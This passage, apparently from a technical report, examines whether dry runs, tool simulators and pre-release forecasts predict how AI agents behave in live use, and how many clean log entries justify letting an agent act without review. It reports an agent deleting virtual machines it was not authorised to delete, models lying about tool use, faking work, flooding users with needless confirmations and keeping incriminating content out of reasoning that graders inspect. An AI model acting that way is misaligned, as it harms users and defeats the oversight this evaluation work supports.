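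The benchmark's scoring is strict, counting a state as wrong if a single field differs, even one that depends on the computer's clock and couldn't be predicted. The models also answered without extended reasoning. But their task was easier in one respect, because they received the exact state before every call. A simulator in a long dry run often has to infer the state from the conversation so far, including its own earlier mistakes.

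A model that predicts single steps well may still get the whole task wrong. *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether three models could pick which of two screens would follow an action on a computer. They were right 77 to 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But when they wrote plans for complete tasks, a language model judged that only 50 to 65% of the plans matched the software's real procedure. When the models were given relevant tutorials, 85 to 95% matched. A simulator of the shop's tools would likewise benefit from the payment company's manual as well as examples of its behaviour.

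### Tests of whole tasks

Simulated results can mislead the reviewer as well as the agent. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect on reviewers by asking a language model to judge an agent's solutions to a set of tasks, when they already knew which solutions had succeeded. With results from the real tools, the judge passed 96.7% of the successful solutions and rejected 87.5% of the failed ones. With simulated results, it passed 91.3% of the successful solutions and rejected the same share of the failed ones.

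The effect on a measured success rate depends on the agent's true rate. If the true rate is 97%, a judge with these error rates would produce a measured rate of about 94% from real results and 89% from simulated ones. If the true rate is 60%, the measured rates would be 63% and 60%, so the simulated figure would be right only because the judge's errors cancel. Since the solutions were set in advance, the test doesn't measure how simulated results would have changed what the agent did.

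Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, measured that effect directly. They trained language models on tens of thousands of recorded runs to act as simulators of four text-based environments. Seven agents then attempted tasks in the real environment and in the simulated one. Afterwards, the researchers took the actions each agent had chosen in the simulation and executed them in the real environment, without letting the agent adjust. These are the averages for one of the two simulators:

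| Environment | Success in the real environment | Success in the simulation | Success when the simulated run's actions were executed for real |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% |
| SciWorld (science tasks) | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% |

The average fidelity gap was within about three points in the first three environments. In WebShop, the simulation underestimated agent performance by about eight points, so simulated results aren't always too high.

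The errors for some individual agents are larger than the averages suggest. In SciWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 66% of real tasks and 46% of simulated ones, while GPT-4 Turbo succeeded on 37% and 50%. An operator who relied on the simulation would have chosen GPT-4 Turbo, which did much worse on the real tasks. The percentages imply that Claude Sonnet 4.5's real and simulated runs covered different numbers of tasks, so the choice of tasks may explain part of its 20-point difference. Even so, an operator can't assume that a simulator with a small average error is accurate for a particular agent.

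The last column matters if the shop plans to carry out logged actions later, as GitHub's gateway does with its queued operations. GPT-4o mini succeeded on every TextWorld task in the simulation, but only 69% of the resulting action sequences worked in the real game. The same agent succeeded 97% of the time when it played the real game and saw real results. A queue of actions built on simulated results can therefore be much less reliable than the agent that produced it, because the agent can't adjust when a real result differs from the simulated one.

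Li and colleagues traced the WebShop problem mainly to search results, which are too varied for the simulator to invent accurately. For GPT-4o, the success rate of the simulated run's actions was 56% of the agent's real success rate. When the simulation started from real search results, the figure rose to almost 100%. This supports running harmless lookups for real.

The simulators were also less reliable for agents that behaved unlike the one in the training data. In SciWorld, the action sequences that GPT-4o mini produced in a simulator trained only on GPT-4o's runs succeeded about half as often as the agent did in reality. Training the simulator on the same amount of data from four agents raised this ratio to 81%. A simulator that the shop trained on its staff's work would probably have the same weakness and be least accurate where the new agent does something that staff don't.

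### Replay from a restored state

If an operator can restore the system to an earlier moment, it can run the alternative instead of predicting it. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, did this in a simulated back office of an online retailer, with tools for refunds, cancellations, stock changes and emails. In this environment a tool's result depends only on the stored data and the arguments of the call, so the same actions always lead to the same state. The researchers used it to test whether a model could repair another agent's failed run by changing one action:

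1. They re-execute the recorded actions from the start up to the chosen step, and check that every result matches the recording byte for byte.
2. They execute the proposed action in place of the original.
3. The same agent continues to the end of the task, five times.
4. As a control, they restore the same state, execute the original action, and let the agent continue five times.
5. The effect of the change is the difference between the two success rates.

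The test used 62 failed runs, chosen because their failures tended to recur. As a control, the researchers restarted these runs at a random step and changed nothing, and the agent still succeeded 28% of the time. So if an operator changes one action and the next run succeeds, that alone is weak evidence that the change helped.

In one task, an agent worked out a customer's compensation for late deliveries but sent an incomplete email. Most of the better emails tried in its place led to success in all five continuations, compared with one in five for the original. Another model proposed raising one refund from €2.66 to €12.26. The agent failed all five times with that change but succeeded three times out of five with the original amount. A reviewer with only the log would have had to guess at both effects.

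The shop could use the same method to test the third premise separately. It would restore a copy of its systems to the moment of the agent's first blocked call, then let the agent continue several times from the result of actually running the call on the copy and several times from the dry-run layer's usual reply. Everything before that point is identical, so a consistent difference must come from the reply and the results that follow it. If 92% of continuations end well after simulated replies and 88% after true ones, the later-step error in the shop's figure is about four points. The shop should grade both sets by the same rules and compare tickets rather than single continuations, because continuations of the same ticket aren't independent.

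Restoring an exact copy of the system requires more control over the software than most companies have. Clocks, random identifiers and changes made by other staff can all make the copy differ from the original. The copy doesn't include the customer or the card company, so their responses have to be simulated or assumed.

Developers of self-driving cars faced the same problem earlier. During tests, a trained driver sits behind the wheel and takes over when something looks dangerous, which leaves no record of what the car would have done. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo simulated what would have happened if the driver hadn't taken over. The data cover 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, Arizona, nearly all of it with a driver on board. Of the 47 collisions and minor contacts in the data, 18 actually happened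 and 29 occurred only in the simulations.

Without the simulations, Waymo's record would have omitted more than half of these contacts, because the drivers had prevented them. But a simulated contact also depends on what other road users would have done, such as whether the driver behind would have braked in time. Waymo had to model those reactions over a few seconds, in traffic governed by well-understood physics. The shop would have to model a customer's reaction to a refund, which may take weeks and which no comparable laws constrain.

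## What happened when simulated forecasts were checked against live use

The most direct way to test a simulation is to forecast how often a model will misbehave, release the model, and count how often it does. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this for successive models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. This is the closest published test of the whole inference from simulated runs to live use, though its main forecasts concern a chatbot's replies rather than an agent's actions, such as refunds.

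### How the forecasts worked

The method replays old conversations with a new model:

1. The researchers draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next response.
3. An automated audit searches these responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
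4. For each tracked kind, the researchers fix a grading prompt, which another model applies to every response. The share of responses it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model.

To test a new version of its agent this way, the shop would take tickets the old version handled, cut each one off just before a reply, and have the new version write that reply.

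Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from harassment to false claims about the use of tools, in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They left out business customers and conversations with attached files. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they registered predictions before the release. After the release, they improved the simulation and registered new predictions on 20 April 2026, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

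Using the same graders before and after release makes the two rates comparable but hides grading errors. If a grader misses half of all wrong refunds, a true rate of 4% will appear as 2% in both the simulation and live use, and the forecast will look perfect. A good match is evidence that the model behaves the same way in both settings and that the old conversations are representative, but not that the grading is correct. This problem could grow because the graders for several categories rely on the model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

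### Forecasts and outcomes

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compared forecast rates with live rates across 60 pairs of category and release, and found a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

Much of the correlation can be achieved without simulation, because common kinds of misbehaviour tend to stay common from one model to the next. For the 20 GPT-5.4 categories alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 between the simulated forecast and the outcome. Using the previous model's live rates as the forecast gives about 0.87.

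Williams and colleagues found that the simulation predicted the direction of change better than OpenAI's older test, which uses "challenging prompts", real conversations that had led earlier models to misbehave. In the 13 comparable cases where a live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the older test's six misses were ties, because no model failed any of its extremism prompts.

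But an operator doesn't know in advance which rates will change a lot. Across all 27 comparable cases, including those with small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the challenging prompts were right in 16.

Williams and colleagues had also predicted that the simulation would beat the simple assumption that every rate stays where it was. They scored each forecast *p* by

−(1/*N*) [*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)]

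where *N* is the number of live responses graded and *K* the number flagged. A lower score is better. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average, so the test gave no support for an overall gain (p = 0.66). These are five of the categories, in incidents per 100,000 responses:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, live | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
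| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's gain on lying about tools roughly offset its loss on fabricated facts. Most of its overall deficit comes from calculator hacking, where the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. The forecast implied that this behaviour would nearly disappear, but it tripled.

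A simulation can reveal that a behaviour exists even if it gets the rate wrong. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers later audited simulated GPT-5.1 responses and concluded that such an audit would have caught the behaviour before release.

This record supports the shop using a simulation to look for new problems and large changes, but not relying on a single forecast rate. If the shop forecast one fraudulent refund in 1,000 tickets and was wrong by the same factor as the calculator-hacking forecast, the true rate would be about 21 in 1,000.

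### Errors from the environment and from the traffic

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because people use the new model differently from the old one. Williams and colleagues separated the two after GPT-5.4's release by running GPT-5.4 again on openings from its own live conversations. This gives

forecast / live rate = (simulated rate on old traffic / simulated rate on new traffic) × (simulated rate on new traffic / live rate)

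The first factor is the traffic error, because only the conversations differ. The second is the environment error, because the model and the conversations are the same. The two errors can partly cancel each other out.

The largest errors came mostly from the simulated environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they had generated the simulated responses with different software from the one that serves ChatGPT. They have since fixed this.

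An operator can check for environment error before releasing a new agent by simulating the agent it already uses. If the shop's current agent issues wrong refunds on 2% of live tickets but on only 1% when the shop replays the same tickets, the simulation understates the rate by a factor of 2. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports such a check on GPT-5.5. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, and several of the misaligned-behaviour errors were too large to be noise.

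For the same reason, OpenAI now compares the new model's simulated rate with the old model's, so that errors common to both cancel. The shop could turn this into a forecast by multiplying the old agent's live rate by the ratio of the two simulated rates. On the published figures for GPT-5.4, this would have raised the harassment forecast from 37 to 54, much closer to the actual 63. But it would have worsened the forecast for sexual content and improved only four of the nine forecasts for categories with both simulated rates available. The environment evidently doesn't distort every model's behaviour by the same factor.

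OpenAI also changed its simulation so much after forecasting GPT-5.5's behaviour that it could not fairly check those forecasts against live use. The shop should keep a working copy of the simulation and graders behind its forecast, or it will be unable to check how good the forecast was.

The traffic error was small partly because successive GPT-5 models had similar users. Williams and colleagues also tried openings from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. With these, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In a companion post, OpenAI notes that the WildChat forecasts were worst where current use differs most from the old conversations, especially for technical and agentic misbehaviour. The age of the data may matter even over a few weeks, since the median variation in rates during one model's deployment was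 larger than the median change between successive models. Updates to the models' instructions may explain part of that variation. The shop should therefore use last month's tickets rather than last year's.

### Whether the model could recognize the simulation

Starting simulations with the openings of real conversations largely removed the signs of a test. Williams and colleagues had separate copies of GPT-5.2 classify conversations as real use or evaluations. The copies labeled 5.4% of real conversations as evaluations, and OpenAI reports 5.1% for simulated ones. For traditional evaluations, the figure was 98.9 to 100%, often because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions.

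These percentages measure how well a model can spot a test when asked, not how often it suspects one while working. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 explicitly considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 0.018% of real conversations and 1.2 to 26.8% of samples from traditional alignment evaluations. On every measure, the rate in simulation was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in live use. This supports the first premise, since suspicion hardly biases a forecast if it is about as common in the simulation as in live use.

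The result may not carry over to a dry run with blocked writes, since GPT-5.2 was mostly answering messages in a chat. A commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that models mention being tested when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly, and that this happens in live use too. If so, a layer that always returns "ok" could make the shop's agent less likely to suspect a test in the dry run than with real tools.

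### A tool simulator that passes for real

Williams and colleagues then tried the method on agents that write software. They used about 120,000 recorded runs of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, by the company's own employees. GPT-5.4 had produced the original runs. GPT-5.5 redid the last turn of each, while another copy of GPT-5.4 acted as the tool simulator. The researchers gave the simulator four kinds of help:

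- The original run, so that an identical call could get an identical answer. This also let the simulator reproduce real failures, such as a lost connection.
- A copy of the code as it stood at the time, in a container where the simulator could run commands that didn't need the network.
- A searchable database of tool calls and responses from other conversations.
- Read-only access to network services.

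To measure realism, a judge also based on GPT-5.4 compared the real and simulated versions of the last turn, shown in random order, and picked the one it thought was real. A perfect simulation would fool the judge half the time. The simulated version passed for real in 11.6% of comparisons without any of the help and in 49.5% with all of it.

The pass rate depends on the judge, though. The researchers spent eight rounds improving the simulator's prompt and the judge's prompt against each other, so the simulator may be tuned to fool this particular judge. In the later test for OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, GPT-5.6 Sol was both the agent and the judge, and the simulated version passed in 42% of comparisons.

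Even a perfect pass rate would not show that the simulator is correct about the state of the system. Suppose the shop's payment company refuses 20 of every 1,000 refunds, always because the customer has already received a partial refund, and the tickets don't show which customers these are. A simulator that refuses 20 refunds at random, in the payment company's usual wording, will pass for real half the time. But it will probably accept all 20 refunds that the real system would refuse, and refuse 20 that would have gone through.

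Simulating refusals at random may be good enough if the shop only wants to know how often the agent retries a refused refund without checking. But it is misleading if the agent responds to a refusal by offering $60 in store credit. The credit looks reasonable in the simulation because the customer is still owed the money, but customers refused by the real system have already received part of it, so the credit overpays them.

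When OpenAI's simulator could run a command on the copied code, it could return a true result instead of guessing. The judge's score mixes these results with invented ones, so an operator should also compare the simulator's replies with the real tool's replies to the same calls, as Wang and colleagues did for Lark, and check the stored data afterwards.

When GPT-5.4 redid its own runs with simulated tools, OpenAI described its misbehaviour rates as "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. This suggests that the simulator was realistic enough to measure misbehaviour rates, at least for a model that tends to follow the recorded path.

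### Simulated customers

OpenAI's chat forecasts stop after one response, so they don't have to simulate the user. The shop has to forecast longer exchanges. If its agent asks for a photo of the lamp, the shop has to simulate the customer's reply, because the real customer is talking to staff.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested how well language models can play customers. They recruited 451 people to act as customers in 165 airline and retail support tasks from the benchmark τ-bench, with three conversations per task. They then had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

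The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. It did better with most general-purpose models playing the customer than with people, but worse with four models trained specifically to imitate users or human-like behaviour. Zhou and colleagues attribute the worse results to those four models' difficulty in following complicated instructions, not to greater realism.

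Simulated customers were easier to serve because they were politer and volunteered more information. Among human customers, 29% of messages were three words or fewer, compared with 1% when GPT-4o played the customer. In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier. GPT-4o answered the agent's questions in full sentences and finished in three turns, while a person typed fragments, couldn't identify the order, and took eight turns.

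Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of similarity to people into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. A separate measure, which compares success on tasks of similar difficulty, is more relevant to an operator who only needs a success rate. On that measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet differed from people by 0.081 on average, the same as one group of people differed from another, although its overall index was only 60.3. The comparison included 31 simulators, so the best result on any one measure is probably partly due to luck.

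Asking a simulator to act more like a person doesn't necessarily help. On 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its error on success rates rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

People's judgments of which conversations had succeeded also differed from the benchmark's results. τ-bench checks whether the final database matches the expected one. The human customers rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check as successful, and 33% of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. With the 63.6% success rate, these figures imply that the customers' ratings differed from the check's result in nearly half of all conversations, even though the overall success rates would be similar, at about 64% by the check and 67 to 68% by the customers' ratings.

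Customer satisfaction and a database check can't replace each other. A customer may be happy with a refund that breaks the shop's policy, and a database check may reject a solution that suits everyone.

The participants were playing customers, mostly in English. All were in the United States and none had their own money at stake, so the gap could be larger or smaller with real customers. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. The shop's employees could play the customer on 100 past tickets, which would show whether the simulated success rate is roughly right or 14 points too high.

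### Long tasks, success rates and rare events

The forecasts that Williams and colleagues checked in detail after release cover single chat responses. In preliminary experiments, they found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. That may hold for behaviours such as harassment, which can occur in any reply. But a refund agent's later steps depend on earlier results, and errors can build up with each simulated result.

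The best evidence on longer chains of actions comes from OpenAI, which forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol, working as a coding agent, would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to. OpenAI then saw "increases of similar magnitude" in live use inside the company. In one case, a user had authorized the agent to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, and unsaved work may have been lost. The agreement between forecast and live use is encouraging, but "similar magnitude" is a looser standard than the factor-by-factor comparison for chat. Some simulations also started from employees' use of a nearly final version of the same model, and an operator with a wholly new agent wouldn't have that data.

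These forecasts also measure misconduct instead of success. One of the 20 categories covers a model that claims to have finished a task when it hasn't, but none covers an honest attempt that gets the answer wrong. The shop's agent could misread the returns policy, politely refuse a customer who was owed $60, and still pass all 20 graders. The study by Zhou and colleagues does measure success, but on benchmark tasks with people playing a part. Neither study compares a simulated success rate with the same agent's success rate on real customers' tasks.

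Very rare failures may be missing from the sample. OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for it. This fails if the new model has a tool that no old conversation gives it a reason to use. If the shop's new agent could delete accounts and the old one couldn't, replaying the old agent's tickets might never lead the new one to try deleting one.

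## How many clean entries a promotion threshold needs

The fifth premise is that the log is long enough. It can fail even if the simulation is perfect, because a rare blunder may not come up. To see what we can infer from the count alone, suppose the other four premises hold: the agent would act the same way live, reviewers grade every entry correctly, simulated results do no harm, and the logged tickets are a random sample of future ones.

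A promotion threshold is the evidence an operator requires before an agent may execute a class of actions without review. The simplest threshold is a fixed number of consecutive clean entries.

### The zero-failure rule

Let *f* be the failure rate that the shop wants to rule out for refunds. If the agent fails at that rate and the tickets are independent, the probability of *N* clean entries is (1 − *f*)ᴺ. The shop wants this to be no more than *d*, its accepted chance of promoting an agent that bad. Setting (1 − *f*)ᴺ = *d* gives

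*N* = ln(*d*) / ln(1 − *f*)

rounded up. An agent with a higher failure rate is even less likely to produce a clean log, so the rule covers all worse agents too. For *f* = 2% and *d* = 5%, *N* is 2.996/0.0202 = 148.3, or 149 entries. Since ln(0.05) is close to −3, a quick approximation is 3/*f*. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

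These are the entries needed at 95% confidence. The last two columns use a formula explained below.

| Failure rate to rule out | Entries with no failures | Entries with one failure | Entries with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 947 | 1,258 |

Taneja and Weber use the zero-failure rule to criticize the common practice of promoting an agent after ten clean approvals, the default in the gate their company sells. Ten clean entries don't rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9%, because an agent that fails that often would still produce ten in a row one time in 20 (0.741¹⁰ = 0.05).

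Ten clean entries are too few to distinguish an agent that never fails from one that fails a quarter of the time. That doesn't make 25.9% the agent's chance of failing on the next ticket. The observed failure rate is zero, and someone who started out thinking every failure rate equally likely would put the chance of failure on the eleventh ticket at 1/12, or 8.3%.

### Logs with some failures

The zero-failure rule also rejects many good agents. An agent that fails on 0.5% of tickets has a quarter of the failure rate that a 2% threshold allows, but it has only a 47% chance of getting through 149 tickets without a failure.

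The exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper-Pearson bound, allows for failures. If the log has *k* failures in *N* entries, the upper bound *u* is the failure rate at which a result that good or better would have probability *d*:

Σ (from *i* = 0 to *k*) C(*N*, *i*) *u*ⁱ (1 − *u*)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = *d*

Here C(*N*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* entries fail. With *k* = 0, the formula reduces to the zero-failure rule. In the shop's log, reviewers passed 970 of 1,000 tickets, so *k* is 30 and the bound is about 4%. The shop observed a 3% failure rate, but it can only claim that the true rate is below about 4%.

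### Entries that resemble one another

Suppose 60 of the 149 refunds are for the same batch of cracked lamps. If the agent gets one right, it will probably get the others right too, so the other 59 add little evidence.

The standard correction is to multiply the number of entries by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average number of entries in a group and ρ is the correlation between entries in the same group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so a requirement of 149 entries would rise to about 283. Kaur warns that this is an approximation and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which the failure rate varies from group to group. For a clean log with the same group size and correlation, the requirement under that model is 22 groups, or 220 entries.

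Repeated runs of the same ticket are usually much more alike. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran two agents 64 times on each question in GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that require reasoning and tools. The correlation between runs of the same question ranged from 0.304 to 0.774, depending on the model and the difficulty. If the shop ran 15 tickets ten times each, its 150 entries would provide only as much information as about 40 separate tickets at the lowest correlation, or 19 at the highest. The more capable model had the higher correlations, so repeats add the least information when an agent is consistent. Repeats are useful for measuring consistency, but the shop should fill its quota with different tickets.

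The shop also has to count the same unit that its claim is about. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's published report on Claude 2, in which Anthropic counted four bad prompts out of 328. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of bad prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and didn't report how many were bad, so readers can't calculate the failure rate per response, which is what users experience. The shop's failure rates per ticket and per refund call can differ in the same way.

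### A grader that misses failures

Suppose an automated grader catches 80% of bad refunds and never flags a good one. If the agent fails on 2% of tickets, the grader flags only 1.6%. The shop therefore has to rule out a flag rate of 1.6%, which takes 186 clean entries instead of 149.

More generally, if the grader flags a share *c* of failures and a share *g* of good actions, then

flag rate = *g* + (*c* − *g*) × failure rate

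*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) builds a test on this formula. It estimates *c* and *g* from a small set of human-graded cases and makes the threshold stricter to allow for errors in those estimates. For example, if the shop's grader caught 16 of 20 known bad refunds, its true catch rate could be as low as 60%. Planning for 60% would raise the requirement to 249 entries and add a second 5% chance of error, because the catch rate could be even lower.

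If the grader wrongly flags 1% of good refunds, even a perfect agent has only a 15% chance of getting through 186 tickets without a flag. A person should therefore check each flagged entry before the shop counts it as a failure.

A grader can also appear to catch failures it can't see. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in an agent's correct runs in a simulated support desk. A model that read only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with four types of fault. Those faults didn't change the reply, so the model was reading the same text as in the clean runs and flagged those just as often. In the formula, *c* equals *g*, so the flag rate doesn't depend on the agent's failure rate. When Mohammadi told the same model to check every step, it caught all the faults of those types and flagged none of the 100 clean runs. The shop should therefore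 test its grader on pairs made up of a clean run and the same run with a planted fault.

In the worst case, the grader catches nothing, and no number of clean entries would justify promotion. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a commercial agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automated gate passed all 100 conversations in a test batch, though human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in the batch. The gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks. A language model in the same system often described the defects in its notes, but the gate didn't use those notes.

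### Many action classes

The 5% chance of error applies to each promotion separately. Taneja and Weber calculate that an operator with 100 permissions should expect about five wrong promotions and has a 99.4% chance of at least one. Both figures assume a worst case in which the agent's failure rate is exactly at the limit for every permission and the results are independent.

The simplest remedy is to divide *d* by the number of promotions. For a 2% limit, this raises the requirement from 149 entries per class to 263 with ten classes and 377 with 100. The increase is modest because *N* grows only with the logarithm of 1/*d*. With ten classes and the 80% grader, the shop would need 329 entries per class.

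Collecting that many entries in every class is harder. Under the scheme in Jarmak (2026), *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, evidence from one class does not count toward another, so a thousand clean refund entries would not help the agent qualify to delete accounts.

### Checking the log every day

Suppose the shop recalculates the exact bound every day and promotes the agent as soon as the bound falls below 2%. That could happen at 149 entries with no failures, at 236 with one, or at 313 with two. An agent that fails on 2% of tickets has just under a 5% chance of passing any one of these tests alone, but a 9.3% chance of passing at least one of the three. That chance keeps rising if the shop continues testing.

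Taneja and Weber's system looks stricter because every rejected action resets the count to zero. But any agent that sometimes succeeds will eventually produce a run of 149 successes. By their formula, an agent that fails exactly 2% of the time needs 965 tickets on average to do so, which is about the length of the shop's dry run. An agent that fails 4% of the time would need about 11,000. Taneja and Weber present the 965 tickets as the burden of promotion on the operator, but that is also how long a borderline agent takes, on average, to get through by luck.

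Sequential tests allow the shop to look as often as it likes. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, explain such tests as a series of bets. Suppose the shop starts with an imaginary $1 and bets that the agent's failure rate is below 2%:

1. Each clean entry multiplies the money by 0.995/0.98, or about 1.015. This is the probability of a clean entry if the agent fails 0.5% of the time, divided by the probability if it fails 2% of the time.
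2. Each failure multiplies the money by 0.005/0.02, or a quarter.
3. The shop promotes the agent if the money ever reaches $20.

If the true failure rate is 2% or more, these bets don't favour the shop, so its chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20. The shop can therefore check after every ticket, but it needs 198 clean entries instead of 149, plus about 91 more for each failure. The zero-failure rule is equivalent to betting everything on a clean entry each time, which would require only 149 clean entries, but a single failure would bankrupt the shop.

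Wald's sequential probability ratio test adds a lower limit at which the operator gives up on the agent. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adapts it to test whether an agent has got worse, and returns "inconclusive" when the evidence is insufficient either way. This reduced the number of trials by 78% in Bhardwaj's experiments. But *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, cites a sequential test that saved at most 32%.

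Statisticians call the money in such a game an e-value. *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (2026) applies e-values to agents' decisions partly because an evaluator can combine them no matter how the decisions depend on one another. An evaluator can also divide the error chance among the looks in advance. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives the *n*th look an error chance of 6*d*/(π²*n*²), which adds up to *d* over an unlimited number of looks. If the shop used this schedule for weekly checks, its first check would have an error chance of 3% and require 173 clean entries.

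A shop that fixes every problem it finds may care more about the chance of a new kind of failure. Li and colleagues designed their sequential bound for this case and tested it on recorded sessions of coding agents, whose failures they sorted into 538 kinds. With correct labels, the bound needed an average of 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. This is far more than the 29 clean entries in the table, because these agents failed often and in many ways. When a cheap but imperfect labeller assigned most of the labels, the number of verified labels fell to 896, but sessions rose to 8,943.

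### A changed agent

All these calculations assume that the past failure rate limits the future one. Li and colleagues note that if the rate could change arbitrarily between draws, past draws would provide no information about the next. A new model or prompt can change the rate in this way. In Bhardwaj's example, a support agent routes 93% of tickets correctly on Monday and 71% by Wednesday because the model's provider updated it without notice. The safe rule is to restart the count after every change.

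This limits how strict a threshold the shop can meet. If it gets 100 refund tickets a week and changes the prompt every two weeks, no version will have more than 200 entries. Even if all of them are clean, the shop can't rule out a failure rate of 1.5%.

A dry run makes restarting faster, because the new version can work through stored tickets in an afternoon. But if the developers wrote the new prompt to fix failures on those same tickets, a clean result is weak evidence about how the agent will handle others. The shop should set aside some tickets that the developers never see.

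### From one action to a thousand

Taneja and Weber calculate that an agent with a 0.5% failure rate will fail an average of five times in 1,000 unattended actions, with a 99.3% chance of at least one failure.

Instead of choosing a failure rate per action, the shop can start from the risk it would accept over the whole period. Suppose it wants the chance of any failure in *M* actions to be at most *r*. The failure rate per action must then satisfy (1 − *f*)ᴹ = 1 − *r*. Combining this with the zero-failure rule gives

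*N* = *M* × ln(*d*) / ln(1 − *r*)

With *r* and *d* both at 5%, the shop needs about 58 clean entries for every action the agent will later execute, or 58,400 for 1,000 actions. If it accepted a 50% chance of at least one failure, it would need about 4,300 for the same 1,000 actions. For refunds, the shop could reasonably tolerate more than one failure, since five wrong payments of $60 cost only $300. For deleting accounts, even one failure might be too many, and the shop will never have a long enough log.

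Clean logs of ordinary length are also weak evidence about rare failures. Kaur compares failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. A clean log of 520 entries multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, so someone who began by thinking the two equally likely would still give the higher rate a 44% chance.

The risk grows faster if people can build on earlier attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task that has several stages. In one example, the agent fails all ten attempts at each of four stages. From this record, testers can conclude with 97.5% confidence that the chance of completing the whole task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts at single stages if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but for only 10 attempts if the agent keeps its progress. A fraudster trying to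 get past four of the shop's checks is in a similar position, so the shop is much safer if every new chat starts the checks again than if a check waived in one chat stays waived in the next.

### Clean entries that a person approved

Many operators count approvals from live use instead of entries in a dry run. The agent proposes an action, a person approves or rejects it, and the operator promotes the agent after enough approvals. Taneja and Weber point out that this record measures the agent and the reviewer together, but promotion removes the reviewer. They know of no way to correct for this from the record alone.

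Suppose the agent proposes 100 refunds, ten of them bad, and the reviewer stops nine of the bad ones. Of the 91 refunds that go through, one is bad, a failure rate of 1.1%. After promotion, all ten bad refunds would go through.

Counting rejections against the agent helps. If each rejection resets the count, this agent has almost no chance of reaching 149 approvals in a row. A long run of approvals is then evidence about the agent, but only to the extent that the reviewer notices bad actions, since a reviewer who approves everything would give any agent a perfect record.

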